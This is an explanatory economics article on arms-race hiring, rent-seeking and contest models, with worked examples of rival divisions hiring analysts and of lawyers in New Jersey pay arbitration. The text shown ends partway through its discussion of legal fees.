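# Positional competition and arms-race hiring: when firms add staff whose work cancels out, and what it costs the economy

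## How a hire can pay for one side and add nothing overall

Positional competition is rivalry over rank, in which one side can move up only if another moves down. Employers compete this way when they hire people mainly to offset a rival's hires. For example, a company may hire a lawyer to answer the other party's lawyer, or a salesperson to call on customers whom a competitor's salesperson also visits. Such a hire can bring in more than it costs. But once the rival has hired as well, the verdict or the customer's choice may be the same as if neither had hired, and both employers are paying an extra salary. Each hire can therefore be profitable for the employer who makes it, even if employers as a group gain nothing. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly in lobbying, monopoly and household spending, and much of the vocabulary comes from those subjects.

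Suppose two cafés face each other across a street. One owner pays a student to hand out leaflets, and twenty customers a day switch from the other café. The *private return* on the student, which is what a hire earns for the employer, is the profit on those twenty customers. The *social return*, which is what the hire adds for everyone together, is close to nothing, because the twenty would otherwise have bought their coffee across the street. Economists call it *business stealing* when a firm's extra sales come from its rivals rather than from new demand. Then the second owner hires a student too, and the customers drift back. The two students now do *offsetting work*, in which each cancels the other's effect on where customers go. If leafleting pays whether or not the other café does it, the owners are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side gains by making a move whatever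 the other does, but both are worse off if both make it than if neither does.

### Rank, and goods that depend on it

The café owners compete on *relative performance*, which means performance judged against rivals. Every candidate can pass a driving test because it has a fixed standard, but when a teacher grades on a curve and everyone studies an extra hour, the grades stay the same.

The British economist Fred Hirsch based a theory of affluence on this difference in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he coined the term "positional good". *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), the Harvard Crimson's review of the book, illustrates his argument with a man at the circus who stands on tiptoe for a better view. Soon the whole crowd is on tiptoe, and everyone has sore feet but sees no better than before.

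Hirsch never clearly defined "positional good", and scholars now use the term in several senses. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's own sense as a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly so, such as an Old Master, a stretch of seashore or a leadership job. The economist Robert Frank uses the term for a good whose value to its owner depends heavily on how it ranks against what others have, and that is the sense used here. In his standard example, described in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004), some job candidates start wearing expensive tailored suits to interviews, and others match them so as not to look shabby. Once all of them have spent more, each has the same chance of getting the job as before.

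Hirsch's sense of positional competition still matters for hiring because it shows that people can end up competing for rank without being vain or envious. If a firm has three senior posts and thirty people want them, the thirty will try to outrank each other on whatever the firm uses to choose. Hirsch thought this led more people to study for longer to reach jobs that once took less schooling.

Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, argues that a spending race arises only when rank matters more for some things than for others. If it mattered equally for everything, people who shifted their spending would lose as much rank in one area as they gained in another. Frank asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller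 house. Offered a similar choice about holidays, most say they would take the longer holiday, even though others get still longer ones. Frank concludes that people spend too much on houses and too little on leisure, which they value for its own sake, and he compares the result to a military arms race. The evidence is people's answers about imaginary worlds, so it supports the direction of the effect better than its size. For an employer, the parallel would be moving money from making the product to outdoing the competitor.

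### Where the theory of rent-seeking came from

A separate line of work started from the puzzle of why monopoly appeared to do so little damage. A monopolist charges too much, so some buyers go without, and economists usually measured the damage by the value of those lost purchases. For the United States in the 1950s, the economist Arnold Harberger put it at around 0.1 percent of gross national product, according to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*. Tullock opened his 1967 paper, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, by observing that such studies uniformly found very small costs for practices that economists normally deplore.

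Tullock's explanation was that earlier calculations had left out what people spend to get a monopoly. Monopoly profit is a *rent*, which is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. A taxi driver who would work for 100 a day but takes home 150 because the city issues few licences has a rent of 50. The earlier calculations treated this income as a transfer from customers to owners, and so not as a loss to society. Tullock pointed out that if others can compete for the rent, they will spend time and money trying to win it, and the holder will also spend time and money to keep it. Drivers who pay a consultant to lobby city hall for one of the few licences are *rent-seeking*, which means spending resources to capture existing income rather than to create new value. *Rent dissipation* is the rivals' total spending on this as a share of the rent. If they spend 40 in total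 to win a rent of 50, they dissipate 80 percent of it.

The theft in Tullock's title is the clearest example. In *Rent Seeking*, Hillman and Long (2017) summarize his argument that the theft itself only moves money from victim to thief, but the hours all the would-be thieves put into planning are lost before anyone steals anything. They also report that the *American Economic Review* rejected Tullock's paper because the idea did "not seem significant enough".

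The name "rent-seeking" came seven years later from Anne Krueger. *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (Krueger, 1974) describes several ways in which firms competed for import licences. Where officials allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could profit by adding plant even with machines standing idle, so capacity grew while output stayed constant. Where officials used their discretion, firms travelled to the capital, employed officials' relatives, or hired the officials themselves when they retired. Krueger also mentions "the hiring of expediters", people whose job is to hurry an application along. An expediter may be worth the wage to the firm, but hiring more of them does not increase the number of licences. Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger* adds a case from Turkey in which exporters shipped stones and dumped them overboard to collect export subsidies.

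Krueger valued the rents at 7.3 percent of national income in India in 1964, and those from import licences alone at about 15 percent of gross national product in Turkey in 1968. She called both figures rough. They also measure the value of the rents, and the amount spent competing for them may have been less.

Influence activities and signalling resemble rent-seeking but don't require a government. In an *influence activity*, people inside an organisation try to sway a decision in their own favour, for example by spending an afternoon on slides about why their team should get the larger office. In *signalling*, people spend effort or money to show a hidden quality. For example, an applicant finishes a hard course partly because a less able applicant would find it harder. Signalling may help an employer choose well, while the slides may not tell the manager anything useful.

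### The standard contest

All of these situations are *contests*, in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a *prize*, or their share of it. When two builders draw up plans for the same kitchen, the job is the prize. Corchón (2007), in *The theory of contests*, lists lawsuits, lobbying, research grants and bids to host the Olympic Games among the cases that one model can describe. Tullock introduced that model in another paper, from 1980.

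Let n rivals compete for a prize worth V to each of them. Effort costs c per unit, and a rival wins with a probability equal to his or her share of all the effort bought. Hillman and Long compare it to buying lottery tickets. Take one rival, who buys x units while all the others together buy Y. The expected profit is the chance of winning times the prize, minus the bill:

V · x/(x + Y) − c · x

A little more effort is worth buying as long as it raises the first term by more than c. That gain, per unit, is V · Y/(x + Y)². It shrinks as x grows, so the rival stops where

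V · Y/(x + Y)² = c

Every rival faces the same sum, and Corchón proves that in the only equilibrium (the only state in which nobody gains by changing course alone) all of them choose the same x. The others' effort is then Y = (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Put these into the condition and it becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = c, which gives

x = V(n − 1)/(n²c)

Multiplying by the unit cost gives each rival's spending, V(n − 1)/n², so all n rivals together spend V(n − 1)/n. Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, three spend two thirds, and ten spend nine tenths. Each rival still has a positive expected profit of V/n², so none regrets having entered.

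With n equal rivals, each wins with probability 1/n, the same chance as if nobody had spent anything and the prize had been drawn by lot. Corchón notes that a ban on the contest would therefore benefit all the contenders, raising each one's expected profit from V/n² to V/n. None of them can secure that gain by abstaining alone. Suppose that two rivals may spend either nothing or the equilibrium amount, a quarter of the prize. If neither spends, each expects half the prize. If only one spends, it wins for certain and keeps three quarters after its spending, while the other gets nothing. If both spend, each expects a quarter. Each rival does better by spending whatever the other does, so this is again a prisoner's dilemma.

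The dilemma is less strict when the rivals can choose any amount to spend on hiring. As one side spends more, the other's best reply is to spend more too, but only up to a point. Beyond that point the best reply is to spend less, and if the first side spends as much as V, the best reply is to spend nothing.

Total spending does not depend on the unit cost c. If a new tool halves the cost of a unit of effort for everyone, each rival buys twice as much, the odds stay even, and the total bill does not change. Other models have the same property. In *Search Contests* (2026), rivals pay for repeated draws from a pool of possible results. Their total expected spending equals the prize whatever a draw costs, so cheaper draws only lead to more draws. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, prove a similar result for signals: if a test becomes easier in the same proportion for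 everyone, signallers waste the same share of the benefit. In the special case of a tournament with a single winner, that share is (N − 1)/N for N candidates, the same as in the standard contest. The question has some urgency because *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in applications for research funding that people associate with AI, which might bring the cost of effort close to zero. That paper leaves open how AI and human effort combine in such a contest.

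The effect of a cheaper tool depends on whether both rivals get it. In Corchón's formula for unequal rivals, halving one rival's unit cost raises its chance of winning from one half to two thirds and its expected profit from a quarter of the prize to four ninths. The other rival's expected profit falls to one ninth. When the second rival adopts the tool as well, both return to a quarter. Each therefore has a strong reason to adopt the tool, even though neither gains once both have it.

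### When the assumptions fail

The result depends on a fixed prize, equal rivals, a fixed number of entrants, and effort that has no other use. Real contests break each of these conditions, with different effects.

Effort may enlarge the prize, as when two research teams compete and the winner's patent is worth more because both worked harder. In the simplest version of Corchón's model, this does not reduce the waste. If each unit of effort costs c and adds a smaller amount, a, to the prize, the n rivals behave as if a unit cost only c − a, so they work more. Their spending minus the value added is still V(n − 1)/n, where V is the prize before anyone has worked on it.

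When the benefit goes to outsiders instead, for instance when a losing bidder's design proves useful to somebody else, the rivals ignore it in deciding what to spend. Their spending therefore stays the same, and the benefit reduces the overall loss by its full value, or may even exceed it. Corchón observes that a planner who cared about welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights but might well subsidise a research contest.

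Unequal rivals spend less. If one of two rivals values the prize twice as much as the other does, and effort costs them the same, the keener rival wins two times in three, and together they spend a third of what the prize is worth to the keener rival. The outcome is also better than a draw by lot, because the prize goes more often to the side that values it more. With several rivals, the weakest may stay out. However, Corchón calculates that a rival who values the prize at more than about 2.4 times the opponent's valuation does better in the contest than in an even draw, and so has no reason to agree to a truce.

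If anyone may enter, the number of contenders depends on what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose each gives up a job that pays r. People enter until the expected profit, V/n², falls to r, so a prize four times as large draws twice as many contenders. Together they still spend V(n − 1)/n on effort, but they also give up earnings of nr, which equals V/n. The two add up to V, the whole prize. Hiring budgets can therefore understate the cost, because part of it is the work able people would have done in another field.

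### Why the prize does not reveal the waste

Rent-seekers seldom publish their expenses, so early writers estimated the cost from the value of the prize, assuming that competition dissipates the rent completely. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, found a case in which this assumption holds on average. In their contest, the biggest spender always wins. Each rival picks an amount at random, because another could beat any fixed amount by spending a penny more. With two or more rivals, the expected total equals the prize. A minimum stake, or a dislike of risk, lowers that total.

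How much rivals spend on a prize depends heavily on how reliably the higher effort wins. When luck plays a large part and extra effort has diminishing returns, even many rivals together will spend less than the prize is worth. Hillman and Long list other reasons for low spending. Members of a group seeking a common benefit, such as a tariff for their industry, leave the work to one another. Contenders who do not know how many others have entered also tend to spend less, at least under diminishing returns. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that when two sides fight a series of battles, expected total effort stays below the value of the prize. The upper limit on that effort depends on the fewest battles in which the contest can end. Tullock came to think that people did far less rent-seeking than the size of the available rents would suggest.

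Spending can also exceed the prize. In Hillman and Samet's contest, two rivals each spend a random sum between zero and V, and about half the time the two sums total more than V. This happens by chance in single contests and averages out over many. Hillman and Long say people would overspend on average only if they acted from emotion or otherwise departed from calculated self-interest, and they cite surveys of laboratory experiments by Sheremeta and others on such behaviour. Krueger's 7.3 percent for India could therefore mean a loss of half that size if two equal firms competed for each privilege under the standard rules, or of the full amount if entry was free.

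So neither the value of a prize nor the size of a payroll is enough to show that staff cancel each other out. One has to look at the particular contest and ask three things about it:

1. Does the outcome change when both sides hire, compared with when neither does?
2. Does the work yield anything else, for the rivals or for outsiders?
3. Can the rivals stop, by agreement or because someone makes them?

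## Rival divisions that hire analysts against each other

Many large companies decide once a year how much each division may invest. The division heads make their case to head office and employ analysts to prepare the forecasts, spreadsheets and slides. These analysts may help the company pick better projects. But their work may also do little more than offset the work of analysts in other divisions, as the following invented figures illustrate.

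Suppose two divisions compete for a budget worth $1.6 million to whichever gets it. Their cases for the budget are equally good, and an analyst costs $100,000 a year. As in the standard contest model, a division's chance of winning is its share of all the analysts working on the bids. In equilibrium, each division hires four analysts. Together they spend $800,000, and each has an even chance of winning, just as it would if neither had hired anyone.

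| Own analysts | Rival's analysts | Chance of winning | Expected winnings | Salaries | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 43% | $686,000 | $300,000 | $386,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | $800,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 56% | $889,000 | $500,000 | $389,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | $800,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | $1,200,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |

If both divisions have four analysts, neither has a reason to change, because moving to three or five on its own would leave it worse off. With one analyst each, the odds would be just as even and each division would be $300,000 better off, but someone would have to enforce that arrangement. If one division keeps a single analyst, the other does best with three, which cuts the first division's expected gain to $300,000. The first then does best with four, and the second adds a fourth in response.

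Suppose an AI tool lets each analyst do twice the work for the same salary. In the standard contest model, cheaper effort does not lower total spending, so each division keeps its four analysts. The company still pays $800,000 in salaries, and head office has twice as much analysis to read.

The formula represents the assumption that when two projects are close on their merits, the one with more work behind it tends to win. It isn't a literal description of how head offices decide, since they don't count analysts and then draw lots.

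### Why head office cannot simply stop listening

Unlike the café owners, the two divisions have a common superior, who could ignore their lobbying. In a 1988 paper and a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explained why this is difficult. They use "influence costs" to mean what an organisation loses through influence activities and through trying to control them.

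They attribute the problem to head office's discretion. If head office can move money from one division to another, each division can gain by persuading it and can lose if the other is more persuasive. The divisions will lobby even if the person in charge is honest and intelligent.

Milgrom and Roberts assume that organisations ignore or punish lobbying wherever they can, but head office often can't, because it depends on the divisions for information. Suppose it promises in January to split the budget equally between two divisions, whatever they submit. In June one division shows that its new plant would earn twice as much as anything the other could offer. Head office would now do better to break its promise. The division heads can foresee this in January, so they put their analysts to work. The same difficulty arises when a firm promises to promote whoever has produced the most and later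 prefers the candidate with the best credentials.

Lobbying within an organisation takes up people's time, as they find out what is on the agenda and shade what they report. It also leads to bad decisions. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which relies on the armed forces for information about their own spending requests. Congress knows that rivalry between the services and personal ambition bias this information, but it can't tell by how much. The rules that organisations adopt to limit lobbying also block some good investments and keep out useful information.

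Part of the effort is purely defensive, and this part comes closest to the analysts in the example. Milgrom and Roberts describe Tenneco's purchase of Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980, when Tenneco was the largest conglomerate (a company that owns many unrelated businesses) in the United States. Tenneco meant to run Houston as an independent subsidiary. But Houston paid its key people large bonuses, and a Tenneco executive explained that "we have to ensure internal equity". Within a year Houston had lost 34 percent of its managers, 25 percent of its exploration staff and 19 percent of its production staff. In such a company, the head of the new division must always be ready to justify its pay to colleagues who would like the same. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that jealousy in other divisions played a part at Tenneco, but they also think head office may simply have seen a chance to cut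 wages. The case is good evidence that a promise not to interfere can fail, but weaker evidence about lobbying, because nobody recorded how much lobbying took place.

### Rules that shut information out

If head office can't promise to ignore its divisions' arguments, it can arrange not to hear them or give up the power to act on them. Some universities, for example, make each school live on its own revenue. Professors still complain that another school has lighter teaching loads or better pay, but they have less to gain from complaining because the university can't easily move money between schools.

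De Beers, which supplied 80 to 85 percent of the world diamond market in 1980, sold rough stones at prices its customers could not negotiate. Its sales organisation sorted the stones into categories, made up a box for each buyer and set the price. Buyers could inspect the box for as long as they liked, but a buyer who refused it received no further invitations. If buyers had been free to haggle over single stones, each would have examined them closely to get a better price, and De Beers would have had to do the same to protect itself. Milgrom and Roberts, who take the case from earlier work by Kenney and Klein, argue that this examination would have done little to direct the stones to the right buyers.

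Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, works out when it is better to shut information out. In his model two managers disagree about a decision that one of them controls. Both see a report on the state of the market, and the manager without control can spend working time skewing it in his favour. The manager in charge knows how strong her colleague's motive is, so she works out how far he will have skewed the report and corrects for it. He skews it anyway because, if he didn't, she would still correct for the skew she expected, and the decision would go further against him. The decision is therefore the same as it would have been with an honest report, and the time he spent is wasted.

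The amount of tilting in equilibrium is

N · α · Δ · φ

where N is the number of decisions the manager does not control, α is how much he cares about them, Δ is the gap between what the two managers want, and φ, a number between zero and one, is the weight that a sensible reader would give to the report. Managers therefore lobby hardest where the report is most informative.

A closed-door policy, under which no report reaches the manager in charge, ends the tilting, but she must then rely on what she already knew. Powell shows that this is worthwhile if her earlier knowledge was fairly precise, the report would have strongly influenced her decision, and the two managers want very different decisions. Wulf (2009), in *Influence and inefficiency in the internal capital market*, finds a milder form of the policy in a model of capital budgets. Head office can use managers' private reports, which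 they may distort, or public signals of a division's prospects, which are noisy but which managers can't manipulate. When managers hold shares in the company, head office may do best to commit to giving the reports less weight than their content deserves.

Powell uses his result to reinterpret a well-known finding by Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, who scored manufacturing firms on eighteen management practices and found that firms with low scores had lower sales and profits and were more likely to go out of business. The usual conclusion is that bad practices hurt firms. Powell suggests instead that a firm whose managers disagree sharply will perform badly and will also have good reason to adopt a closed-door policy. Forcing such a firm to open its doors would make matters worse. This holds only if firms choose their practices well, and Powell accepts that some may have chosen theirs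 by mistake.

Finance chiefs surveyed by Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024) in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* reported that top managers knew division heads had their own interests and information. To guard against this, top managers used several layers of approval, divisional budgets, reporting requirements and pay schemes. They also relied heavily on their own opinion of each division head's ability, which gives division heads something else to lobby about.

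### Selling a division, or regrouping the rivals

A company can also end the contest by selling one of the competing divisions, a remedy that Margaret Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts analysed in 1992. In the 1992 model, as Scharfstein and Stein describe it in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), managers of divisions with poor prospects try to convince head office not to shrink them. They fail, and the investment goes where it should, so the only loss is the managers' time and effort. After a sale, the division's managers have no head office to persuade. In the analyst example, a split that gave each division its own funds would save $800,000 a year, but the company would lose whatever it gained from owning both.

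Ownership and rules also affect each other. In Powell's model, if both managers care equally about two decisions, the total amount of lobbying is the same whether one manager controls both decisions or each controls one. But when one manager controls both, the other does all the lobbying, and the work given up for it is worth twice as much, because a manager gives up his least useful hours first. A company that brings two businesses under one boss therefore needs rigid rules more than two independent firms that deal with each other do. On this view, companies put up with bureaucracy because the lobbying would otherwise be worse.

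*Distributional conflict in organizations* (Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd, 2007) applies the standard contest model to a company in which divisions first fight over the budget and the teams inside each division then fight over its share. If four teams all compete directly, they spend effort worth 75 percent of the budget. If head office groups them into two divisions of two, the total falls to 62.5 percent, because each team has only one close rival and must share anything it wins from the other division with the other team in its own. If the divisions become separate companies with half of the money each, only the fights inside them remain, and the total falls to 50 percent.

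With two teams in one division and ten in the other, selling a division raises spending on lobbying instead of lowering it. The twelve teams spend about 53 percent of the budget on lobbying when they belong to one company, and 70 percent when they are split into two companies with half the money each. In the single company, each team in the large division would keep only a small part of anything it helped win from the small division, so it leaves the lobbying to the others. The small division ends up with about 96 percent of the budget, and its two teams waste less in dividing it than ten would. That might be a terrible way to invest. Inderst and colleagues deliberately leave productivity out of the model and warn that it is not a full theory of when to sell. The model does show that the division that lobbies most may be the wrong one to sell, because its presence discourages the others from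 lobbying.

### Evidence from company budgets

Company accounts don't record the hours managers spend lobbying, so economists have looked at how firms divide investment money among their divisions. Rajan, Servaes and Zingales studied diversified American firms between 1980 and 1993 in *The Cost of Diversity* (2000). In their model, each division can make an investment that suits the whole company or one that protects its own position. If divisions have similar resources and prospects, money should flow to the better opportunities. If they differ widely, head office may have to pay the weaker ones to cooperate, and money can flow to the least efficient division.

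The data fitted this prediction. *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a working paper, used 108,050 observations, each covering one business segment of one firm in one year, according to the NBER's summary. On average the stock market valued diversified firms 9.6 percent lower than comparable single-business firms, although some conglomerates traded at a premium. Firms whose divisions had more varied opportunities were worth less and put more of their money into the wrong divisions.

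It is less clear that lobbying was the reason. Rajan and colleagues doubted it, because large divisions in their data gave up money to small ones, and they presumed that large divisions had more influence. Inderst and colleagues reply that this presumption may be wrong. In their model the small division lobbies harder and wins more, so the same data count in favour of their theory of lobbying.

Scharfstein and Stein use a model to explain why lobbying distorts investment when head office could pay a troublesome manager in cash. In their model, the chief executive has interests of her own. The manager of a weak division loses little by neglecting it, so he spends his time on conferences and contacts that make him attractive to other employers. To keep him, the chief executive must offer him either cash or a larger investment budget. Cash would come out of funds she would rather use otherwise,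 so she gives him the larger budget, and the shareholders bear most of the cost.

*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) provides evidence for this account from 165 companies that were conglomerates in 1979. Their divisions' investment hardly responded to the opportunities in each industry, while independent firms' investment did. The problem was worse where top managers owned few shares. By 1994, 55 of the companies had sold their unrelated divisions to concentrate on one business, and their investment had come to resemble that of independent firms in the same industries. Another 53 were still conglomerates, and nearly all of the rest had been acquired.

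Judith Chevalier objected in 1999 that divisions of conglomerates may differ from independent firms in ways that the data do not capture. Robert Gertner, Eric Powers and Scharfstein responded by following the same divisions before and after they left their parent companies. Divisions' investment was much less sensitive to their opportunities before they left. This comparison accounts for fixed differences between divisions, but companies may choose to release a division just when its prospects are changing.

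*Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2013) offers the most direct look inside a company, using one multinational conglomerate's planned and actual budgets and a survey of its business unit heads. When the company had a cash windfall, the more powerful and better-connected heads got larger allocations and invested much more. Their units then performed worse, which makes it hard to argue that these managers simply had the best projects, though the study covers only one company.

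None of these studies counts the analysts whom rival divisions employ against each other or measures how much of their work cancels out, so they provide no measured figure to compare with the $800,000 in the example. They do show that power and position affect budgets, which gives divisions a reason to hire people who can argue for their side.

### Evidence from laboratory firms

Experiments can measure the effort directly, on a small scale. In *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2015) divided 248 students into 62 miniature firms, each with one manager and three employees. For five periods of ten minutes, they could add up tables of 36 numbers or browse the internet. Each correct table was worth 60 cents, and the manager received 40 percent of the firm's output. In half of the firms the employees split the rest equally, and in the other half the manager decided each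 employee's share. In some firms of each type, employees could also press a button that inflated their own output on the manager's screen. Each press froze the employee's screen for 30 seconds, about half the time it took to finish a table.

The employees' share of output was fixed, so one employee could gain from a false figure only at the others' expense. Where the manager decided pay, 55 percent of employees inflated their figures in a given period. Those who exaggerated by no more than two tables raised their share of the pay by almost four percentage points, while larger exaggerations brought no gain. Output per period was $16.25, which was 12.7 percent lower than the $18.62 in firms without the button.

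Frozen screens took up only 4.6 percent of employees' time, so they explain only part of the loss. Managers also trusted the figures less. Among managers who checked their employees' output, an extra percentage point of apparent contribution brought an employee 0.57 points of pay where nobody could cheat, but only about 0.25 where employees could. Employees therefore earned less for hard work and did less of it. If something similar happens with budget requests, the analysts' salaries understate the cost of hiring them, because division heads also have less reason to find good projects.

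Equal pay did better than discretionary pay when employees could inflate their figures, at $17.64 against $16.25, and worse when they could not. The $1.39 advantage could easily be due to chance, but the change in the gap between the two pay schemes was statistically significant. This supports Milgrom and Roberts's case for rigid rules. Contrary to the theory, 36 percent of employees under equal pay still inflated their figures in a given period, although they could not earn more by doing so. Corgnet and colleagues suggest that these employees cared about how they ranked in the manager's eyes.

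In simpler experiments, players receive some money and can use it to buy chances of winning a prize, as in the standard contest. Roman Sheremeta reviewed such experiments and found that players usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. If division heads behaved the same way, the forecast of four analysts each would be too low. Division heads may be more restrained than laboratory players, since they usually have to justify a new post to someone else.

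### When opposing analysts are worth their pay

So far the analysts have told head office nothing useful. *Advocates* (Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, 1999) formalizes the main counterargument, that two opposed advocates may uncover more than one neutral investigator. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the argument works.

Head office can approve project A, approve project B, or leave things as they are. Evidence may exist for either project, both, or neither. Looking for each kind costs the searcher $10,000 worth of effort and succeeds one time in four. If both kinds turn up, they cancel out and head office leaves things as they are. Searchers can't hide what they find, but head office can't see how hard they look, so it pays a bonus only when its decision changes.

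A single investigator who looks into one project earns the bonus 25 percent of the time. If he looks into the other as well, his chance rises only to 37.5 percent, because the second finding may cancel the first. To induce him to make the second search, the bonus must be at least $80,000, and head office then pays $30,000 on average for $20,000 worth of effort. If two advocates each get a bonus for winning approval of one project, each succeeds 18.75 percent of the time. A bonus of about $53,000 is enough for each of them, and head office pays them $20,000 in total on average. If searches succeeded half the time, no bonus, however large, would induce the single investigator to look into both projects, since his chance of earning it would be 50 percent whether he looked into one project or both.

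The argument holds only if head office has to base rewards on the decision rather than the evidence. If it can recognise a thorough report and pay for it, one investigator is enough. The argument also supports having two sides, but gives no reason to put four people on each.

Laux (2005), in *On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting*, goes further and defends lobbying that contains no information. Suppose a manager enjoys running a larger division, and enjoys it more if the new project does well. A good project is worth $60,000 to him personally and a poor one $20,000, and he knows only that the two are equally likely. If approval takes no effort, he will propose the project without investigating it. If head office instead demands meetings, presentations and financial analyses that are $40,000 worth of trouble to him, proposing blindly would bring him nothing on average,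 but investigating first and proposing only a good project would bring him an average of $10,000. He will therefore investigate if that takes less than $10,000 worth of trouble, and head office can infer what he found from his willingness to fight for the project. With a requirement of $30,000 or $50,000, finding out would be worth only $5,000 to him. Laux proves that the incentive to investigate is strongest when the requirement equals the manager's average benefit from the project. Head office may accept some mistaken approvals or refusals to stay close to that level.

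Laux's manager has to meet a fixed standard, and extra slides gain him nothing once he has met it. But when two divisions compete, each one's effort raises the standard for the other. Head office can also learn from a manager's willingness to prepare a case only if he has to do the work himself. If four analysts prepare it at the company's expense, or an AI tool does it in minutes, he can propose a poor project as easily as a good one.

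*The Design of Information Acquisition and Sharing* (Migrow and Squintani, 2023) shows that paying division managers for beating each other encourages them to gather information but may discourage them from sharing it. If the divisions' markets are similar and research is not too expensive, head office does best to tie each manager's pay to the other division's results. A manager who passes on guesses instead of doing research then lowers his own pay, because his colleague relies on them. If the markets have little in common, each manager's pay should depend on his own division's results. Migrow and Squintani mention British Petroleum's exploration arm, which John Browne split into almost 50 semi-autonomous units in the early 1990s. The unit heads at first attended mainly to their own units, and the company then began to reward and promote them for helping other units as well.

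Suppose the eight analysts in the example do improve the decision, so that head office picks the better of two projects 75 percent of the time instead of half the time. The company then gains, on average, a quarter of the difference in value between the projects. Because the analysts cost $800,000, they are worth hiring only if the projects differ in value by more than $3.2 million. This calculation leaves out the $1.6 million prize because that is what a division gains by winning, whereas the company gains only when the better project wins.

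The first hires may be worth far more than the last. If one analyst on each side would raise the chance of a correct choice to 70 percent, those two are worth their $200,000 when the projects differ in value by more than $1 million. The other six cost $600,000 and add five percentage points, so they are worth hiring only when the difference exceeds $12 million.

If an AI tool halves the cost of analysis and head office can keep the amount of analysis unchanged, the bill falls to $400,000, and the work covers its cost once the projects differ in value by more than $1.6 million. If the divisions double their output instead, the bill stays at $800,000. Even if the additional analysis raised the chance of a correct choice from 75 to 80 percent, the projects would have to differ by almost $2.7 million for all the analysis to cover its cost.

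## Lawyers in pay disputes and lawsuits drafted with AI

Economists have better data on opposing lawyers than on the analysts of rival divisions. From 1978 to 1995, New Jersey sent police officers and firefighters to arbitration when they could not agree on pay with the town that employed them. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) uses data on which side had a lawyer and which side won in 814 of these cases. It tests whether the two sides were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by hiring a lawyer but both end up worse off if both hire one than if neither does.

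### How to work out what a lawyer wins

New Jersey used *final-offer arbitration*, in which each side proposes a pay rise and the arbitrator must choose one of the two proposals. If the town offers 4 percent and the union asks for 6, the arbitrator can award 4 or 6 but not 5.

Ashenfelter and colleagues assume that the arbitrator first forms a view of what would be reasonable and then picks the nearer offer. In the example, the town wins if the arbitrator thinks a reasonable rise is below 5 percent, the midpoint of the two offers. The parties don't know the arbitrator's view in advance, so the model treats it as a random draw from a bell curve with mean u and standard deviation s. If the town offers m and the union asks for n, the town wins with probability

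P = Φ( [(m + n)/2 − u] / s )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The higher the midpoint is compared with u, the more often the town wins. With many cases and many different midpoints, one can work backwards from the arbitrators' choices to u and s.

A lawyer who persuades arbitrators moves the mean. The union's lawyer raises it from u to u + a, and the town's lawyer lowers it to u − a. One can therefore estimate a, in percentage points of pay, from how much more often a side with a lawyer wins when the offers are the same. The fee is x, also measured as a percentage of the wage bill. Compared with a case in which neither side has a lawyer, the payoffs are:

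| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Town has no lawyer | Town 0, union 0 | Town −a, union a − x |
| Town has a lawyer | Town a − x, union −a | Town −x, union −x |

Suppose a is $20,000 and the fee, x, is $5,000. If the town has no lawyer, the union gains $15,000 by hiring one. If the town has a lawyer, the union loses $5,000 if it hires one and $20,000 if it doesn't. The union is better off hiring either way because a is larger than x, and the same is true for the town. Both sides therefore hire and pay $5,000 each, and the average award is the same as if neither had hired.

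The argument also requires that a side gain something by hiring a lawyer before its opponent does. If the opponent could always respond at once, neither side would benefit from being the only one with a lawyer. In New Jersey, a case usually lasted several months and often a year or more, with long gaps between hearings, so a side that hired late could lose ground.

### What happened in New Jersey

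When neither side had a lawyer, the town won 41 percent of the time. When only the town had one, it won 71 percent, and when only the union had one, the town won 19 percent. When both sides had lawyers, the town won 45 percent, which is not statistically different from its 41 percent when neither did.

These figures don't account for the offers, and a side with a lawyer might have won more often because it made a more moderate offer. Ashenfelter and colleagues therefore used the 620 cases with known offers to compare cases from the same year with similar midpoints between the two offers. A lawyer still raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. The union's lawyer raised the pay increase the arbitrator considered reasonable by 2.12 percentage points, and the town's lawyer lowered it by 2.48.

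A permanent pay rise of 1 percent for one police officer had a present value of perhaps $2,000 to $3,000. Lawyers charged unions about $5,000 a case and towns up to $15,000, so a lawyer was well worth hiring even for a force of five to ten officers. At these rates, the two sides together spent up to $20,000 a case, or up to about $8.4 million over the 421 cases in which both had lawyers.

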